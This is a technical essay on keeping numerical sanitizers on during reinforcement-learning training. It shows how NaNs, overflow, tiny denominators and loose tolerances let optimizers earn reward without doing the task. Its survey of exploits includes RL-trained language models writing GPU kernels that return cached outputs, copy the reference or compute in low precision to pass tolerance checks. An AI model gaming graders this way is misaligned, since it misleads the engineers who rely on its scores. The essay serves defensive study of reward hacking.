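# Keeping numerical sanitizers running during reinforcement-learning training

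## How invalid arithmetic becomes a high reward

A numerical sanitizer is a check that reports invalid or inaccurate arithmetic, such as a division by zero or an overflow, while a program runs. A compiler can build one into the program, a numerical library can offer one as a setting, or the processor can interrupt the program at the faulty instruction. Programmers usually run sanitizers during testing and switch them off afterwards. That habit may not suit reinforcement learning, which trains a system by searching for the behaviour that scores highest. If the scoring program contains an arithmetic fault, behaviour that achieves nothing may get the highest score. There appears to be no controlled comparison of training with and without sanitizers, so the argument for leaving them on rests on derivation, practice in related software and reports from training runs.

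Training is a loop. The policy, which is the system being trained, chooses an action, and a simulator carries it out. In the widely used interface that *Gymnasium* (2024) describes, only a function called `step` moves the simulation forward. The reward code, which engineers write for the task, then turns what happened into a number. An optimizer changes the policy to make actions with high numbers more likely, and the loop repeats, often millions of times. Language models go through the same loop with a grader in place of the simulator. In *ReSyn* (2026), the model produces several candidate answers to a question, a verifier marks each one 1 or 0, and the update makes the answers marked 1 more likely. In both cases, performance on the task affects the update only through the number.

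### Floating-point exceptions and integer overflow

Most reward code computes with floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation, and nearly all processors handle them according to a standard called IEEE 754. The standard defines five exceptions, which are events where an operation has no ordinary exact result. By default, the processor records the exception in a status word, returns a fixed default value and continues, as the GNU C Library manual explains. A program can instead ask for a trap, which interrupts it at the instruction that raised the exception and normally ends it. Oracle's C and C++ compilers leave all traps off, but its Fortran 95 compiler turns on the traps for invalid operations, division by zero and overflow, so the same reward formula could stop one program and pass unnoticed in another.

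The last column below shows what NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, does by default, according to its *Floating point error handling*. Several of the examples come from Oracle.

| Exception | Example | Default result | NumPy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | 0.0/0.0, or the square root of −1.0 | NaN ("not a number") | prints a warning |
| Division by zero | 9.9/0.0 | plus or minus infinity | prints a warning |
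| Overflow | twice the largest representable number | infinity, under the usual rounding | prints a warning |
| Underflow | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the tenth power | an imprecise tiny number, or zero | nothing |
| Inexact result | 2.0/3.0 | the rounded value | nothing |

IEEE 754 deliberately lets a program continue by default after an invalid operation. In *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754*, Kahan (1997), who led the design of the standard, gives the example of a routine that searches for a point where a function equals zero. The routine may try a value for which the function is undefined. If it gets back a NaN, it can try another value, whereas a trap would abort the whole search. Kahan writes, "What turns an exception into an error is bad exception-handling." His reasoning assumes that a later part of the program checks the result. Reward code often has no such check, so the result goes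 straight to an optimizer.

IEEE 754 covers only floating-point numbers. Integer types have no NaN or infinity to return when a result does not fit, so the result wraps around. A 16-bit integer holds values from −32,768 to 32,767, and in NumPy 32,000 × 3 in 16 bits gives 30,464, which is the true product minus 65,536. NumPy's *Data types* gives an example where even the sign is wrong, with 100 to the ninth power coming out as −1,486,618,624 in 32 bits.

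The sign can also flip from negative to positive. Suppose reward code subtracts 1 from a signed 16-bit score for every collision. After 32,768 collisions the score is −32,768, and one more collision makes it 32,767, the highest value the score can hold. That value is an ordinary number, so later code cannot detect that it is wrong without knowing which scores are possible. An optimizer would have trouble finding this fault because every collision before the last one lowers the score, but a multiplication can wrap in a single step.

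Python integers grow as needed and never wrap, but a programmer can lose that protection without noticing. *An unexpected numpy overflow* (2025) describes a running total that began as a Python integer. Adding one 32-bit NumPy integer turned the total into a 32-bit integer, which later overflowed.

### A walker that earns the maximum by standing still

A constructed example shows the floating-point cases. An engineer wants a simulated two-legged walker to move efficiently, so at each step the reward code pays the distance covered divided by the energy used, with a cap of 10 to stop one freak step from dominating the training:

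```python
reward = min(10.0, distance / energy)
```

Both quantities are NumPy floats. Caps like this are common. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) mentions clipping as an alternative to rescaling rewards in some environments, and cites earlier work in which the choice had a large effect on training. A normal gait that covers, say, 0.1 metres for 0.05 units of energy earns 2 per step, while three other states earn 10.

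| State | Distance | Energy | Quotient | Reward | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gait | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | inexact at most |
| A | 0 | 0 | NaN | 10 | invalid operation |
| B | 0.001 | 0 | infinity | 10 | division by zero |
| C | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1000 | 10 | inexact at most |

In state A the walker stands still with its motors off. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a guide from the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, points out that plain Python raises an error at such a division, which would have stopped the program. The engineer used NumPy, which prints a warning and returns NaN. By default, Python shows a repeated warning from the same line of code only once, so a million such divisions may leave only one warning in the log.

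The effect of a NaN on the reward depends on how Python finds a minimum. D'Aprano (2020), in *Python Language Reference Documentation*, proposed documenting the rule that if x is a NaN, then x < 3, x > 3 and x == x are all false, while x != x is true. Sweeney (2021) explains that `min` takes its first argument as the current minimum and replaces it whenever a later value is smaller. In min(10.0, NaN), the test NaN < 10.0 is false, so the result stays at 10.0 and standing still receives the maximum reward. In min(NaN, 10.0), the NaN is the current minimum and the test 10.0 < NaN is also false, so the result is NaN. The order of the arguments, which makes no difference for any pair of ordinary numbers, therefore determines whether the fault produces a high reward.

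Belopolsky (2011) reported this asymmetry to Python's developers, who closed the report as "not a bug" because `min` makes no guarantees for values without a total order. A later discussion among Python programmers, *Minmax function alongside min and max*, sets out two more consistent conventions. Under the 2008 revision of IEEE 754, a minimum ignores a NaN and returns the other number. The alternative is to return NaN whenever either argument is NaN. Either convention is reasonable for most purposes, and Kahan leaned towards ignoring the NaN. For the walker, however, a minimum that ignores NaNs gives a reward of 10.0 for standing still, regardless of argument order, whereas NumPy's `minimum` gives a reward of NaN. According to Stable-Baselines3, such values spread through training until all the numbers in the model are NaN or infinite. This makes the run worthless but alerts its owner to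 the problem, which a reward of 10.0 does not.

Comparing a NaN with a number gives an ordinary true or false, which can hide the invalid arithmetic. Suppose a grader for numerical answers returns 0 if the error exceeds 0.01 and 1 otherwise. If a submitted answer is NaN, the error is also NaN, the test "error greater than 0.01" is false, and the grader returns 1. A grader that returns 1 if the error is at most 0.01 and 0 otherwise would reject the same answer, although the two graders agree on ordinary numbers. Kahan complained that some compilers treat such pairs of tests as interchangeable, so a compiler might replace the safe version with the unsafe one.

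State B produces a high reward without a NaN. The walker starts to topple, and its body moves forward a millimetre before the motors have used any energy. 0.001/0 gives infinity, and the minimum of 10 and infinity is 10 in either order. Kahan held that a floating-point division by zero is harmless provided the program handles any invalid operation that follows from it. None follows here, because comparing infinity with 10 is valid. But his argument concerns programs in which infinity is a sensible intermediate value, and the flaw here is primarily in the engineer's formula, which treats a fall as infinitely efficient. Underflow can also make the energy zero. If the simulator works in single precision and computes energy as a product of two values around 10⁻²³, the result is too small to represent and becomes exactly zero, with no warning from NumPy.

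In state C the walker topples in the same way while one motor twitches. The quotient is 1000, which the cap cuts to 10. The arithmetic is correct, and the only exception it could raise is "inexact", which most floating-point operations raise anyway, as Oracle notes. Checks for NaNs, infinities or exceptions therefore can't distinguish this step from real walking. Because the reward is meaningless even though the arithmetic is correct, state C is on the border between a numerical fault and a badly designed reward.

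The walker's formula has a fault that occurs in real projects. Thomas and colleagues catalogued faults in reinforcement-learning programs, using 2,787 posts, code changes and bug reports from GitHub and Stack Exchange. One entry is a reward function that does not account for all the behaviour the system might produce. The catalogue does not give the number of these cases that involved division, but the walker's formula fits the entry because the engineer wrote it with walking in mind, and it works for walking but does not account for other behaviour.

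### What the optimizer does with the score

How strongly does one faulty step pull on the policy? GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method for language models, gives a simple way to work it out. In the form that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out, the method makes several attempts at the same problem and computes for each attempt an advantage:

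advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Let the walker make eight attempts. Seven walk honestly and average 2 per step; the eighth happens to stand still and averages 10. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 2.65. Each honest attempt then has an advantage of about −0.38, and the attempt that stood still has one of +2.65. A single accident has made walking less likely and standing still a good deal more likely.

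If the cap were removed and the eighth attempt passed through state B, its reward would be infinite. The mean would then be infinite, the standard deviation would be NaN because it involves infinity minus infinity, and all eight advantages would be NaN. Training would break down at once. The engineer added the cap for stability, but in this case it allows training to continue and be steered by the fault.

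The constant ε in the formula is the usual fix for zero denominators, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists missing epsilon terms among the sources of NaNs in training. The fix works well in GRPO. When every attempt earns the same reward, the standard deviation and every numerator are zero, and 0/ε is 0, so the optimizer correctly learns nothing from the group. The fix works less well in the walker's formula. With energy + 0.00000001 as the denominator, state A gives 0/0.00000001, a reward of 0, which removes that fault. State B gives 0.001/0.00000001, or 100,000, which the cap reduces to 10. Kahan described the same effect in a different calculation, where a tiny constant in the divisor replaced infinite values with huge finite ones. The reward for toppling is still 10, but the division by zero that a sanitizer could have reported no longer happens, so state B is now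 another case of state C.

### Why the checks are usually off

The sanitizers programmers know best are compiler features. *NSan* (Courbet, 2021) describes sanitizers as tools that find bugs automatically, and presents one that repeats each floating-point operation at higher precision and compares the results. *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, part of the C and C++ compiler Clang, detects integer overflow, among other things. If a program adds 1 to 2,147,483,647 in a 32-bit signed integer, the sanitizer prints the file, line and column of the addition. Its default checks leave out floating-point division by zero because IEEE 754 defines the result. That default makes sense for scientific software, but with it a C++ version of the walker would pass through states A and B without triggering a report.

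There are good reasons to keep sanitizers out of finished software. *PartiSan* (2017) reports that developers turn them off in released versions because they slow programs down. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers for security, adds that production defences cannot tolerate false alarms, since each one terminates the program, while some are tolerable during testing. Clang's documentation warns that the support code for its sanitizer may weaken a program's security in production, and Clang offers a reduced version for production use.

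Only part of this applies to a training run, which normally has no outside users to protect and whose engineers can read the reports. The slowdown does apply, because a slower simulator means fewer episodes for the same money. But training can run the reward code on states that a test suite would miss. A test suite covers the states its author thought of, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever earns the most reward. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, normal walking earns 2,000 and standing still earns 10,000, so a policy that has reached state A a few times by chance may end up triggering a division of zero by zero at nearly every step.

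## Numerical faults that optimizers have exploited

The walker is an invented example, but optimizers have found comparable faults in real programs. A numerical exploit is behaviour that earns reward because the arithmetic is wrong, not because it accomplishes the task. Most of the cases below come from evolutionary search, which scores a population of candidate solutions with a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a single policy.

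Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both optimize for a score, so a fault that one exploits may well be exploited by the other. But many evolutionary algorithms only rank their candidates, so a candidate with infinite fitness wins, whereas an infinite reward in GRPO ruins the run. An evolutionary case therefore shows that an optimizer could reach a fault, but not that reinforcement learning would have benefited from it.

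Lehman, Clune and colleagues used mailing lists to ask digital evolution researchers for anecdotes. From 90 submissions they chose 32 "greatest hits", which they published in 2020 as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The collection can't be used to estimate how often such exploits occur, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, and exploits that escaped notice could not be included. Researchers also tend to fix such faults without publishing them.

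### An aircraft brake with a perfect score

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums for each 10 metres of cable. The program had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms within 335 metres without exceeding limits on cable force, hook force and the pilot's deceleration (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). A simulator ran each landing and the scoring code added a penalty for each failure, so a perfect program scored zero.

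Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, report that evolution produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt had expected a hard problem, and when he found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. According to this account, the programs created a force so large that its calculation overflowed, because "numbers too large to store in memory roll over to zero". The calculated force of zero meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which gave a perfect score.

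That explanation does not fit floating-point arithmetic, which the evolved programs could use, because a floating-point overflow never gives zero. A 32-bit integer product can wrap to zero, but only if the true product is a multiple of 2³².

*An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002), written much closer to the event, describes a different fault. The evolved programs returned a NaN in one particular state of the simulation. The simulator mishandled the NaN, and the simulation reached its goal without using any energy. Soon every program in the population did the same. Feldt traced one simulated landing, easily spotted the fault, fixed it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

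The NaN account is more credible, because it is 18 years older and agrees with how floating-point numbers behave. Neither account includes the faulty code, but the scoring rules that Feldt published in 1998 show how a NaN could have improved a program's score. One penalty applied if the aircraft stopped beyond 335 metres, and another if its speed at 335 metres was greater than zero. Both comparisons are false for a NaN, so a program that turned position and speed into NaNs would have escaped both penalties.

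The two accounts may also describe parts of one chain of events, though this is conjecture. A huge pressure can overflow to infinity, and later subtracting infinity from infinity gives a NaN. Java, the language of the simulator, converts a NaN to 0 when a program stores it as an integer, which would produce the zero force. The NaN could also have come from dividing zero by zero, unless the system guarded against it. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) lists division among the operations available to every evolved program.

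A numerical sanitizer would have fired under either account. Java does not offer floating-point traps, so in practice the sanitizer would have been a boundary check, which tests a component's output (here, the brake pressure) for NaNs and infinities. If an integer overflowed, only an integer-overflow check would have caught it at the source.

More testing in the same simulator would not have helped, because the simulator would have given the same perfect scores. In the 1998 experiment, Feldt ran the best program from each run through 10,000 landings in that simulator. He warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is a single point of failure.

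### Free energy from long time steps

A simulator divides time into steps, and an optimizer can exploit the resulting error even if the computer carries out every operation correctly. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

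A spring without friction shows where such energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity, ω its angular frequency and h the length of a step. Euler's method computes

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

The spring's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into that expression gives the old energy multiplied by exactly 1 + h²ω². The true energy is constant, so the h²ω² term is entirely error. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a spring that oscillates at 1 radian per second gains about 1% more energy each second. At 20 radians per second, the energy grows about fiftyfold every second. Sims's simulator was more complicated than a spring, but the formula explains why this kind of error would reward rapid twitching but not slow strokes.

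Lehman and colleagues do not say how Sims noticed, although impossible speeds are easy to see in an animation. He patched the simulator, and the creatures then evolved other ways of moving. No sanitizer would have reported an error, because the only exception involved is "inexact". Even NSan's higher-precision comparison would have found nothing, since Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω² at any precision. A useful check would have had to test a physical limit, such as that a creature can't gain more energy than its joints supply.

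Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short a time step each robot needed, and it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the physics engine then pushed them back up. The energy from these pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

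If the push grows in proportion to the depth, as it does for a spring, the energy grows with the square of the depth. A time step ten times as long lets a falling cell sink up to ten times as deep and return with up to a hundred times the energy. The team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. The anecdote doesn't include how they discovered the fault. Every number stayed finite, so again neither traps nor NaN checks would have caught the fault. A plot of time step against score might have shown that the best robots were the ones simulated with the longest time steps.

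In another anecdote from the collection, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. Many energy formulas divide by the distance between atoms, which was zero here, so the calculation may well have raised an exception. The published account does not give the formula, so the anecdote cannot be classified. The physicists patched their model, the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

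### A rollover that earned nothing

A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train a neural network to maximize its score in the Atari game Q*bert. The network found a sequence of actions that completes the first level without the game advancing to the second. The platforms blink, and the player keeps gaining points until the time limit. This raised the best reported score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter restarts from zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over about nine times, which makes the exploit look at first like integer overflow.

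The points came from a bug in the game's logic, and the rollover was a by-product. Even the game's original developers had not known about the bug, though they had worked on a different version. If the reward code had simply subtracted the last counter reading from the current one, a gain of 200 points that moved the counter from 99,900 to 100 would have registered as a loss of 99,800. The published score of nearly a million implies that the evaluation counted across rollovers, but Lehman and colleagues do not explain how.

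They do not record how the team noticed the bug either, but the fortyfold jump in the score probably alerted them. A sanitizer for integer overflow would probably have missed the rollover, because 99,999 is a decimal limit, not that of a binary integer type. A range check tests whether a finite value lies within limits known to be possible for the task. It might have flagged the score if someone had set the limit near earlier players' best score.

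### Forgiving verifiers in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is also evolutionary, but a language model makes the changes. It keeps a population of programs, has the model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the results with a user-supplied evaluator. The scores determine which programs survive but do not train the language model, so this is not reinforcement learning. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

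One problem was to find a polygon in which every vertex is equidistant from four others. The first verifier used floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes exact equality unreliable, so it accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by placing many of the points in virtually the same location.

Suppose, for example, that the verifier treats distances as equal if they differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰. An optimizer could place four points within 10⁻¹¹ of each other at one end of a circle's diameter, and four more, just as close together, at the other end. The distances from any point to the four opposite it differ by at most 10⁻¹¹, so every vertex passes. The eight points form a valid convex polygon, but they don't help answer the mathematical question. The trick is obvious when the points are plotted, but a sanitizer won't detect it, because the program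 computes all the distances accurately and the fault is that the verifier accepts unequal distances as equal.

The fix was to make the verifier strict, for instance with exact or interval arithmetic. Exact arithmetic represents numbers without rounding, so the verifier can check for true equality without a tolerance. Interval arithmetic computes upper and lower bounds guaranteed to enclose the true value. It can prove that one quantity is smaller than another, but it can't prove that two distances are equal, because an interval around zero doesn't show that their difference is exactly zero. It therefore suits problems about inequalities better than this one.

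Optimizers can also exploit gaps between the points a verifier tests. Georgiev and colleagues mention verifiers that approximated a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, by a discrete version. A verifier that tests only multiples of 0.01 would accept cos(200πx) as positive, because the function equals 1 at all those points, although it equals −1 halfway between them. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. A verifier that checks the sofa only at separate moments can miss a collision with the wall in between, much as Cheney's simulator missed cells sinking into the ground. To prevent this, the team gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa.

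### GPU kernels within tolerance

Reinforcement learning proper comes in with GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Language models can write them, and the reward seems simple to define: compare the kernel's output with that of a trusted reference, and if they match, pay for speed. KernelBench, a benchmark for this task, makes the comparison with `allclose`, a function from the machine-learning library PyTorch. It accepts numbers a and b if

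|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. According to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), KernelBench sets both to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. By default the function rejects NaNs, so a NaN can't pass as a correct answer here.

Tolerance checks are weak when the correct outputs are small. One KernelBench task is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row holds 393,216 numbers, so the average correct output is about 0.0000025. Even the stricter tolerance is 40 times that size, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass with every element wrong. The paper found two kernels that exploited this tolerance. A model had written them in ordinary sampling, without any optimization towards a reward, but the paper notes that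 the benchmark's graded structure encourages people to use it as a reward.

A purely relative tolerance would reject the zeros, but it would also reject harmless rounding errors wherever the correct answer is exactly zero. An absolute tolerance scaled to the typical size of the correct output is more practical. A sanitizer does not help here because writing zeros involves no arithmetic.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, and some of the model's kernels saved an earlier output and returned it for later inputs, which is much faster than computing a new one. A saved output should fail the comparison with the correct one, but in a few cases it was within the tolerance and passed. This can happen in the softmax task because the correct outputs are so small that nearly any two of them are within the tolerance of each other. *CUDA-L1* adds that engineers can't anticipate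 such behaviours and discover them only during training.

A rare exploit can spread quickly once training rewards it. *Kevin* (2025), another paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that when the model can't yet solve a task, fraudulent kernels are likely the only ones with a positive reward, and normalizing the advantages reinforces them disproportionately. If one such kernel in a GRPO group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the other seven fail and get 0, its advantage is +2.65. The walker that stood still among seven honest attempts had the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward. Capping the reward therefore does little to weaken a rare exploit.

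In *Kevin*, however, the model copied the reference implementation or called it from within its own code. *Kevin* moved to a stronger base model and gave a reward of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports similar behaviour in another reinforcement-learning project, including kernels that only copied a finished result and kernels that the program never called. None of these exploits were numerical, so checks on arithmetic would not have caught them.

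Outside training, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) counted exploits among kernels that AI agents submitted to a benchmark. The most common was to compute in lower precision, for example with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and convert the result back before validation. It appeared in 259 kernels, or 6.4% of submissions. Run-time checks and a language model that inspected the code together flagged 589 submissions for exploits of all kinds. The 6.4% comes from one benchmark and can't be used to estimate the rate in training runs.

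Whether a low-precision kernel passes depends on the size of its numbers. In the common 16-bit format, rounding 0.1 causes an error of at most 0.00003, well within KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance. For numbers between 1 and 2, the error can reach 0.0005, which exceeds the tolerance. The format's largest value is 65,504, so a check for infinities would catch a kernel that exceeded it. Below that limit, the only floating-point exceptions are inexact results and perhaps underflow. A comparison with a higher-precision calculation would measure the loss, but someone would still have to decide how much loss is acceptable, which the tolerance was supposed to settle.

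*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an exploit that looks numerical but relied on the choice of test inputs. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that skipped the operation for inputs of the benchmark's size and performed it correctly for other sizes. The benchmark reported a 374-fold speedup. Because the output was exactly right for positive inputs, the exploit involved no arithmetic error and did not depend on the tolerance.

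### Three kinds of numerical fault

A sanitizer would clearly have fired in only one of the numerical cases, Feldt's brake. The others got past the scoring code with finite numbers, and catching them would have required knowledge of the task, such as the energy available to a creature or the size of a correct output. Exceptions may be more common than these cases suggest. A NaN often wrecks a reinforcement-learning run within a few updates, and an engineer who fixes such a run has little reason to publish an account of it.

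| Kind of fault | Case | Optimizer | Would a sanitizer have fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an exception | Feldt's aircraft brake | evolutionary search | yes, on the NaN or the overflow |
| Inaccurate but finite numbers | Sims's swimmers | evolutionary search | no |
| Inaccurate but finite numbers | Cheney's soft robots | evolutionary search | no |
| Loose tolerance | AlphaEvolve's polygons | evolutionary search with a language model | no |
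| Loose tolerance | softmax kernels | none (ordinary sampling) | no |
| Loose tolerance | low-precision kernels in *SOL-ExecBench* | AI agents on a benchmark | only if a value overflowed |
| Loose tolerance | saved outputs in *CUDA-L1* | reinforcement learning | no |
| Unknown | Punch's carbon atoms | evolutionary search | possibly, on a division by zero |
| Bug in game logic | Q*bert | evolutionary search | no |

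## Why tests before training miss these states

A project that runs its sanitizers only in tests before training, and fixes whatever they report, can still miss numerical faults that arise during training. A clean test puts an upper limit on a fault's rate only for the behaviour tested, and training then changes that behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. The first point is ordinary statistics. The second follows from the objective that the optimizer maximizes, although a real run may never get as far as the theory allows. Most of the relevant experiments concern faults other than numerical ones.

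### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a division by zero occurs in one episode per million under the policy before training. If the episodes are independent, a test of n episodes includes the fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the fault's rate per episode. A test of 10,000 episodes, the number of landings Feldt used to test his best brake programs, would have about a 1% chance of including it.

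A clean test does rule out frequent faults. If a fault occurs with probability p per episode, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. For 10,000 episodes the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the actual rate of one in a million. Lowering the limit to the actual rate would take about 3 million clean episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) puts the minimum test length for a fault of rate ε at 1/ε episodes. A test of that length still misses the fault 37% of the time, so 95% confidence takes about three times as many episodes.

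Even the limit of 3/n assumes that the episodes are independent. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator produces the same episode every time it starts from the same state, so 10,000 episodes from 100 starting states amount to only 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3%. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind in its own tests, where 3,200 overlapping trajectories contained only four independent ones.

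Training runs are much longer than tests. In ten million episodes, the one-in-a-million fault occurs about ten times even if the policy stays the same, and the chance that it never occurs is 0.005%. Runs of this size don't need a large budget. Singh trained walking policies on a 2017 laptop, with 4,096 simulated robots taking 100 steps per update for 500 updates, or about 205 million steps per policy.

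Uesato and colleagues compared testing with training on agents that had already learned their tasks, such as keeping a simulated humanoid standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, longer than the training itself, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. When the team tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents, random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them.

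These failures were falls, but the same counting applies to any rare event, including numerical faults. A fall reduces the humanoid's reward, so training makes falls rarer, and a test of an early policy overstates the danger. The main difference is that a numerical exploit earns reward, so training makes it more common after the test. If its rate stayed at one in a million, ten million episodes would include about ten bad ones, which would hardly matter.

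### How the reward multiplies a rare fault

The size of the rise can be worked out for a simple case. Let an episode have two possible outcomes, an honest one and a faulty one that earns Δ more reward. The starting policy produces the faulty outcome with probability p, and the optimizer can choose a new probability q. Many training methods for language models subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two outcomes, and leaving out a constant, the optimizer maximizes

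q·Δ − β·[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the extra reward from the fault. The square bracket is the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

Δ = β·[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

and therefore

q/(1 − q) = exp(Δ/β) · p/(1 − p)

This is a maximum because the penalty curves upwards everywhere. Training to the optimum thus multiplies the odds of the fault by exp(Δ/β). Solving for q gives

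q = p·exp(Δ/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(Δ/β))

Kwa and colleagues use the same exponential reweighting in their proofs for distributions with any number of outcomes. The table applies the formula to a fault that starts with a probability of one in a million.

| Δ/β | Odds multiplied by | Optimal probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 77% |
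| 20 | 485 million | 99.8% |

Most of the change happens as Δ/β rises from 10 to 20. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the honest attempts fail, so Δ is 1. The fault ends up in 2.2% of episodes when β is 0.1 and in nearly all of them when β is 0.05. An engineer might well halve β to let the policy learn faster. With no penalty, the optimal policy produces the fault every time, however rare it was at the start and however small its advantage.

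The 10,000-episode test had a 1% chance of including the fault. The same test on the policy in the third row would include it about 215 times. The test was therefore long enough to reach the fault with the policy that training produces, but it was run on a different policy.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can permit such a large change because it grows only with the logarithm of the outcome's rarity. Making a one-in-a-million outcome certain adds a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model (a neural network trained to score answers) would rate highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the starting model. Producing it just 1% of the time would add a penalty of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only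 about 0.026. The penalty is therefore a good defence against outcomes that the starting policy would essentially never produce, but a much weaker one against one-in-a-million outcomes, even though a tester would very rarely see them.

The formula treats Δ as fixed, but dividing by a tiny number can produce a reward of almost any size. The main result of Kwa and colleagues applies to such rewards. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero, while doing no better at the real task. Such a policy makes extreme values slightly more likely and changes nothing else.

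Small denominators produce heavy tails. Suppose the walker's reward has no cap, the walker moves one millimetre, and its energy use is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. The reward then exceeds t whenever the energy is below 0.001/t, which has probability 0.01/t. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in 100,000 steps, and rewards above a million once in 100 million. The average reward is infinite before training begins. The theorem assumes a finite average, so this example is more extreme than the cases the theorem covers.

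Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. In one test, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. But both reward models are neural networks that rate text, so the finding is weak evidence about handwritten formulas that contain a division. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed problem, which is a point in favour of the walker's cap. But the cap limits Δ, and Δ is finite in every row of the table.

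### Faults on a slope and isolated faults

The formula describes the best policy but not how training reaches it. An optimizer learns only from episodes that occur, so reaching that policy depends partly on whether the states near the fault also give more reward than usual.

Training can lead the optimizer to a fault that the starting policy almost never triggers, because reward can rise steadily on the way there. Suppose the walker's reward is distance divided by energy, up to a cap. If it covers 0.01 metres using 0.005 units of energy, it earns 2. Covering the same distance with 0.0025 units earns 4, with 0.00125 earns 8, and with 0.001 reaches the cap. The arithmetic is correct at each of these points, and each reward is higher than the last. The optimizer therefore moves towards zero energy without first hitting the fault by chance, so the fault's rate under the starting policy hardly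 matters, even if it is 10⁻³⁰. Sims's swimmers probably evolved this way, since slightly faster twitching gave slightly more free energy.

State A, where the walker stands still with its motors off, is different because the policy has to land on it by accident. The reward jumps to 10 only when distance and energy are both exactly zero. A walker that stands still but uses 0.05 units of energy earns 0. Until both values reach zero, a small change towards standing still appears to make the policy worse. The 16-bit collision counter is another isolated fault that the policy can only reach by accident.

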